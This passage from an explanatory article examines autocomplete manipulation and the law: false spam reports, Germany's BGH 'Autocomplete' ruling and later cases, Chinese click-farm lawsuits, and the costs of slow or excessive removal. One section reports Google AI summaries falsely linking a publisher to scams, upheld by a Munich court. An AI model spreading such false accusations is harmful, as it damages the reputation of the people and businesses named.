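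A rival could falsely report a genuine suggestion, such as "best coffee in Millbrook Harbour Café", as spam without faking any searches. A reviewer without the query log would have little basis for a decision, but staff with access to it could check whether the searches came from many unconnected people. Neither Google nor Hazen and colleagues give a figure for how many reports are false. Such a figure would show how far outsiders can use the process against genuine suggestions at Naver, where every removal for abuse followed a report.

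### What the German court required

People who can't get a suggestion removed have sometimes gone to court. In 2010, a French appeals court ordered Google to stop suggesting "arnaque" ("scam") after the name of a distance-learning school, according to Hiemstra. Google argued that an algorithm had generated the suggestion from real searches, but the court held the company responsible.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) examined this argument in detail in *Google “Autocomplete”* in May 2013. The case concerned a company that sold food supplements and cosmetics, and its founder, whom the judgment calls R.S. When someone typed the founder's name, Google suggested adding "Scientology" or "Betrug" ("fraud"). The founder denied any connection with either.

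A lower court in Cologne had dismissed the claim. The court thought the suggestions meant only that other people had searched for those words together, or that the words appeared on linked pages, and that this was true. The claimants had brought up attempts to manipulate the suggestions, but the court did not think such attempts changed what the suggestions meant.

The BGH disagreed about the meaning, reasoning that people expect a suggestion to have some real connection with what they typed, because a search engine chooses combinations likely to help them. The two suggestions therefore implied a factual link between the founder and Scientology or fraud. For the appeal, the BGH assumed that no such link existed, and it held that people don't have to accept false statements of fact about themselves. The suggestions violated the claimants' personality rights, which in German law protect a person's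 reputation and, to some extent, a company's.

The BGH also treated the suggestions as Google's own content because Google's program had produced them from users' searches. Google therefore could not rely on the legal exemptions for companies that only store or transmit other people's material. Austria's Supreme Court reached the same conclusion in OGH (2016).

The BGH limited Google's liability by holding that a search company generally has no duty to check all its suggestions in advance, because that would make autocomplete impossible or unreasonably difficult to run. Filters might be necessary for a few subjects, such as child pornography. Otherwise, the duty to check begins when the company learns of a violation. Once the affected person points out an unlawful suggestion, the company must prevent such violations in future.

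The BGH sent the case back to the court in Cologne, which ruled in April 2014. Raab (2014), in *Google Obliged to Delete “Autocomplete” Entries*, explains that the result depended on how Google had responded to each complaint. Google had removed "Betrug" quickly, so the claim over that word failed. It had refused to remove "Scientology", replying that its system created the suggestions automatically and that it could not meet individual requests. The court issued an injunction over "Scientology" but awarded no compensation, because it did not consider Google seriously at fault.

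Deleting one version of a suggestion may not satisfy this duty. LHR, a law firm that represented another entrepreneur, describes a case in which Google made changes after a complaint, but the suggestions still appeared if someone typed "b" after the first search word. A Cologne court ordered Google to stop showing them. But the appeal court in Frankfurt refused an injunction over autocomplete, according to a case note, *OLG Frankfurt* (2023).

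The BGH's reasoning is most useful to victims of planted suggestions because it doesn't depend on who made the searches. If the Harbour Café were in Germany and had never poisoned a customer, the owner could notify Google without having to prove that a rival had organised a campaign. The ruling would be much less useful against a planted advertisement such as "best coffee in Millbrook Harbour Café", because a competing café that lost its place to that suggestion could hardly argue that the phrase damaged its reputation.

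### When a suggestion leads to an AI summary

A harmful suggestion can now lead to a Google AI summary that spells out the accusation in full sentences. In LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich considered AI summaries that linked a publishing house to scams and subscription traps. The summaries appeared when users searched for the company's name with the German word for "scam". Nobody disputed that autocomplete had suggested this search to people who typed the name.

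The publisher complained on February 2, 2026. Google replied the same day that it could not deal with complaints sent to the address the publisher had used, and referred it to an online form. The publisher used the form, but a search on February 10 still produced a largely similar summary. On February 24, Google asked for more information. Later summaries included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts.

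Google argued that it could be liable only after learning of an obvious violation. The court held Google directly liable because the summary was its own content, and ruled that it could not rely on the exemptions for hosts and search engines in the EU's Digital Services Act. The May 28 injunction prohibited most of the disputed claims and set a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

The Munich court ruled on the AI summary, so its judgment doesn't make Google directly liable for the suggestion that led to the summary. The same accusation can therefore create different duties in a suggestion and in a summary. Under the BGH's ruling, Google may wait for a complaint before it checks a suggestion, but the Munich court did not allow it to wait for one before dealing with its AI's false claims.

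### Lawsuits against people who fake activity

The German cases were against the search company, but in China, platforms have used unfair-competition law against businesses that sell fake activity. According to MLex's *Baidu wins over click farm in China's first court challenge* (2022), a Beijing court ordered Woai Networks Technology to pay Baidu 2 million yuan (about $310,000). Baidu had accused Woai's click-farming platform of interfering with Baidu's search algorithm. MLex calls the decision the first of its kind in China.

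Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat, took a similar dispute to a court in Chongqing. According to China IP Magazine, the defendant, Shutui, set up six websites between December 2017 and July 2019 to take orders for fake clicks, views and reads on Tencent's services, and passed the orders on to other people.

Both cases concerned fake activity in general and did not decide whether selling an autocomplete suggestion is unlawful. The reasoning in Baidu's case could probably extend to selling suggestions, since fake searches also interfere with a search algorithm. China's *Interim Provisions on Countering Unfair Competition Online* (网络反不正当竞争暂行规定) are broad enough to support such a claim. Article 2 forbids businesses to disrupt competition online or harm the lawful interests of other businesses or consumers. Article 5 lets anyone report a suspected violation to the market regulator,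 which must deal with the report promptly. A café that lost customers to a rival's planted suggestion could therefore complain even if the suggestion never mentioned the café.

Suing a seller could prevent many campaigns at once, whereas removing suggestions deals with them one by one. But the platform has to identify the seller and prove what it did. A group of thirty friends searching on their own phones has no order book or payment records to use as evidence. The South Korean convictions don't establish how a court would treat such a group, because the people convicted had used malware on other people's computers.

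### The cost of removing too much or too late

Google accepts that its systems block some useful predictions, especially those with names, because people can still type the query themselves. This is a good answer for people who already know what to look for, but less convincing when the suggestion would have told them something new. If the Harbour Café really had made several customers ill, the suggestion "Harbour Café Millbrook food poisoning" could warn people who would not have thought to search for it. The owner would then have a strong reason to report the suggestion as false even though it was true.

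The BGH's ruling may encourage companies to accept such reports, because a company risks a lawsuit if it leaves a disputed suggestion in place but probably risks very little if it removes a true one. The reviewer may also be unable to find out who is right.

Waiting also does harm. In the Cologne case, the founder complained about the suggestion "Scientology" on May 4, 2010. The suggestions disappeared after the claimants served a temporary injunction on May 27, 23 days later. If 200 people a day saw a false food-poisoning suggestion for that long, it would appear 4,600 times, and those people would not learn from its later removal that it was false.

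A company could hide a reported accusation for a few days while someone checks it. As in the earlier running-total example, this could remove a planted phrase that depends on taps, while a phrase with enough unprompted searches could reappear after the review. This is unfair to genuine suggestions with smaller audiences, which may also depend on taps. A false reporter could exploit the method by complaining every week, unless the company required new evidence each time.

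Promotional suggestions are less urgent to remove. If "best coffee in Millbrook Harbour Café" stays on the list for another week while staff examine the query log, competitors may lose a few customers, but nobody is falsely accused. The company can leave the phrase in place until it has evidence of a campaign, which also makes a rival's false report less useful.
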